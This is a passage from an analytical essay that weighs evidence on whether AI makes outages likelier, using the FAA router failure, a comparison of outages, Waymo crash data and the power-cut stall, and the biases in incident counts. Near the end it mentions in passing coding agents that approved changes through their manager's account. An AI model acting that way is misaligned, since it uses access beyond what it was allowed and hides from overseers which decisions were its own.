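The next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours. A contractor, L3Harris, was moving part of the FAA's network in Arkansas from copper wire to optical fibre. A newly installed router there began sending floods of connection requests, and one in Texas may have done the same. Military Aerospace's *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* gives the rate as about 1,000 attempts every four to five seconds. The traffic overwhelmed older equipment and made radar and radio links unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct high-altitude flights.

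The FAA, L3Harris and the router's maker describe the cause differently. In testimony reported in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that a technician had failed to install the router on 21 October. He said that when the technician returned on 13 November, a hidden fault in the fibre line kept the router from configuring itself properly. The technician forced the installation through, and the flood spread over a backup copper line. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026), the router's maker believes that the router worked as the installer had configured it.

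These accounts may describe different steps in the same failure, but they assign blame, and perhaps financial liability, to different parties. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked for an investigation of the contractor. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he also conceded that the FAA should have overseen the contractor better.

The same type of router had already been installed in the network at least 68 times without trouble. Under the 3/T rule, counting installations instead of hours, that record rules out only failure rates above about 4%. The FAA expects to convert more than 3,600 routers, so even a rate of one in 500 would mean about seven failures. The failed attempt in October deserved more weight than the 68 successes.

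Leveson and colleagues credited air traffic control's safety to loose coupling between sectors of the sky. But the centres that control those sectors share a communications network, so one router could disrupt most of them at once. The loose coupling in the air still mattered. About 3,500 aircraft were flying when the FAA halted departures, and they landed safely. Planes on the ground could wait safely, so the failure was very expensive but not deadly. Duffy said the FAA's new AI tool, SMART, had played no role, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026).

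### How the cases compare

Amazon has published too little about its retail outages to include them here.

| Failure | Last relevant change | What people presumed | AI's reported role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | None identified | Heavy trading meant willing buyers | None |
| Knight Capital | Switched on that morning | Unused code was harmless | None |
| AWS | None identified | A check would still hold when the update finished | Not mentioned |
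| Cloudflare | 23 minutes before | An internal file would stay small | The file was for a model, but the model did not fail |
| Microsoft | Traffic moved 15 hours before, defect over three months old | Tests on weaker machines were enough | Company denies any |
| US air traffic | Same day | Trouble with one router would stay local | Officials deny any |

Four of the six failures happened within a day after a change, which fits the second premise. But counting only failures exaggerates the danger of change, because a busy company changes something nearly every day and most of those days pass without a failure. Microsoft's failure also weakens the case for slower releases, since the company had released the defective update over several weeks.

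The support for Perrow and Leveson is stronger. In all six cases, automated equipment made the trouble worse by doing what it was designed to do, such as selling more, trying again or moving traffic elsewhere. None of these failures required AI. They show why adding AI to a tightly coupled system could be dangerous, but they aren't evidence that doing so has been dangerous in practice.

AI may have contributed indirectly to other outages that November by speeding up repairs. When AI finds security flaws quickly, attackers can use similar tools, so companies have less time to test a fix before installing it. Gunter Ollmann of the security company Cobalt describes this pressure in TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years*. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of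 national intelligence, blamed an outage of the National Security Agency's classified network on patches for the PHP flaws, after which some systems had not restarted properly. The agency mentioned only scheduled maintenance.

If Clayton is right, AI disrupted a system it had not built or run. That would support the second premise, though the flaws were real and leaving them unrepaired was also risky. Clayton's explanation does not fit the Microsoft or FAA failures, which began with a network fix and a cable replacement.

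### Whether a bad week shows a trend

Within a week of the Microsoft outage, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency also reported failures. According to a count by the researcher Rohit Krishnan, cited by TechRadar, this was probably the worst run of outages since August 2013. T.J. Marlin, head of Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared cause, perhaps AI.

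Whether the week was improbable depends on how often major outages normally occur. Suppose they occur independently, at an average of one a week. The chance of six or more in a given week is then about 0.06%, but 13 years contain about 676 weeks, so the chance of at least one such week is about 33%, and the week would be unremarkable. If the average is one a fortnight, that chance drops to about 1%, and the week would be very suspicious. There is no agreed count of major outages to show which average is closer to the truth.

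Outages are not fully independent either, because many companies share the same cloud providers and network equipment. An outage at one supplier can lead to several news stories. Journalists also report small failures more readily after a large one. TechRadar itself concludes that a week is too small a sample to show a trend.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis provide better evidence about AI as a part of an engineered system, because their operators record miles driven as well as crashes. By June 2025, Waymo's taxis had driven about 96 million miles in several US cities with nobody at the wheel. Waymo calculated that they had been in 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have been over the same distance, and 80% fewer crashes causing any injury.

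Waymo's researchers count the company's crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. They estimate the human crash rate from police records of crashes on similar roads in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise their estimate of the human rate for minor-injury crashes, because some of these are not reported to the police.

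The researchers work for Waymo, and each adjustment involves judgement, but the difference is too large for small errors in the method to explain. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars, so a sober driver in a modern car would be harder to beat. The record is also too short to compare deaths. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so only one or two deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo had driven.

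This record is evidence against a simple version of the argument. Waymo's driving model is opaque and its engineers keep changing it, yet according to these figures its cars crash much less often than human drivers do.

A crash rate leaves out failures that affect many cars at once without causing a collision. On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic signals across much of the city. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service.

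Waymo said that its cars could treat a dead traffic signal as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dead signals that day. But a car sometimes sent a request for a remote employee to confirm its interpretation of the situation. During the power cut, these requests arrived faster than employees could answer them, as in an overloaded code-review queue, so the delays grew and cars waited in the road.

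Waymo had set up the confirmations as a precaution when it had fewer cars. Asking for confirmation made sense for a single car at a dead signal, but Waymo had not examined the assumption that only a few cars would need help at the same time. An engineer could have foreseen the problem, because power cuts are common and affect every signal in an area. Human drivers also get confused at dead signals, but they don't all depend on the same office for an answer. Waymo said it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

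The two results are compatible because a fleet can have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still be more likely to all stop at once, as controller B's cars did on ice. A city deciding how many robotaxis to allow would need to know both the crash rate per mile and the largest number of cars likely to fail at the same time.

### What cases cannot show

Knowing how many outages involved AI is not enough to tell whether AI makes them likelier. Suppose a company has 20 outages in a year and AI-assisted changes caused eight of them. What this means depends on how many of the company's changes were AI-assisted:

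| Share of changes that were AI-assisted | Failure rate of AI-assisted changes, relative to others |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 times as high |
| 40% | The same |
| 70% | 0.29 times as high |

Agents now write the first draft of more than 40% of new pull requests on GitHub, so many outages will follow changes that AI helped write, even if AI has no effect on how often outages happen. Measuring its effect requires comparing outage rates for similar changes made with and without AI, because a team may give its agents easy work or restrict them to less important systems.

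The published cases are not a fair sample either. AWS commits to publishing a report only when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers, so most small failures and near misses stay private. But the press is more likely to cover a small failure if AI may have been involved. The Kiro disruption drew wide coverage, although it affected a single service in one region and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. A list compiled from company reports would include too few AI failures if companies prefer not to mention AI, while a list compiled from the news might include too many.

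Incident databases can also present disputed causes as established. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, attributes outages in both Amazon's shop and AWS to inadequate review of AI-generated code. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved and that AWS was affected. The entry is marked as AI-generated and carries a warning that it does not represent the OECD's official views, but a researcher who counted entries would record Amazon's outages as a confirmed case.

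Early denials deserve the same caution. Marcus Rogers, a forensics specialist at Purdue, asked how companies that did not yet know what had gone wrong could already rule out a cyberattack. His objection also applies to companies that rule out AI before finding the cause.

Hindsight also makes failures look more foreseeable than they were. It is obvious after Cloudflare's outage that the company should have checked the file's size, but beforehand the assumption about its size was one of thousands that engineers might have examined, and nearly all the others were probably correct.

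### What incident reports would have to record

Most outage reports explain how the failure happened and how engineers repaired it. To test the argument about AI, they would also have to record:

- **The change:** what had changed, how large the change was, and how long before the failure it went into service.
- **AI's role:** whether AI wrote the change, reviewed it, advised the person who made it, acted on the live system or made decisions within it, and what access it had.
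- **The checks:** which tests and reviews covered the behaviour that failed, and whether a person or a machine carried them out.
- **The spread:** how many users and other systems the failure reached, how fast, and what stopped it.
- **Near misses:** similar faults that somebody caught before they did harm.
- **Exposure:** how many changes the company made in the same period with and without AI, or how many hours or miles a model was in use.

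Companies would have to collect some of this information before anything goes wrong. At the startup where coding agents approved changes through their manager's account, for example, anyone writing an incident report could not have told which decisions were the agents' and which were the manager's.

Exposure figures are probably the hardest to obtain, because companies treat them as commercial secrets and have little reason to publish any that might embarrass them. Amazon has said that it sees no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* quotes The Register as noting that Amazon has not released the data others would need to check this.
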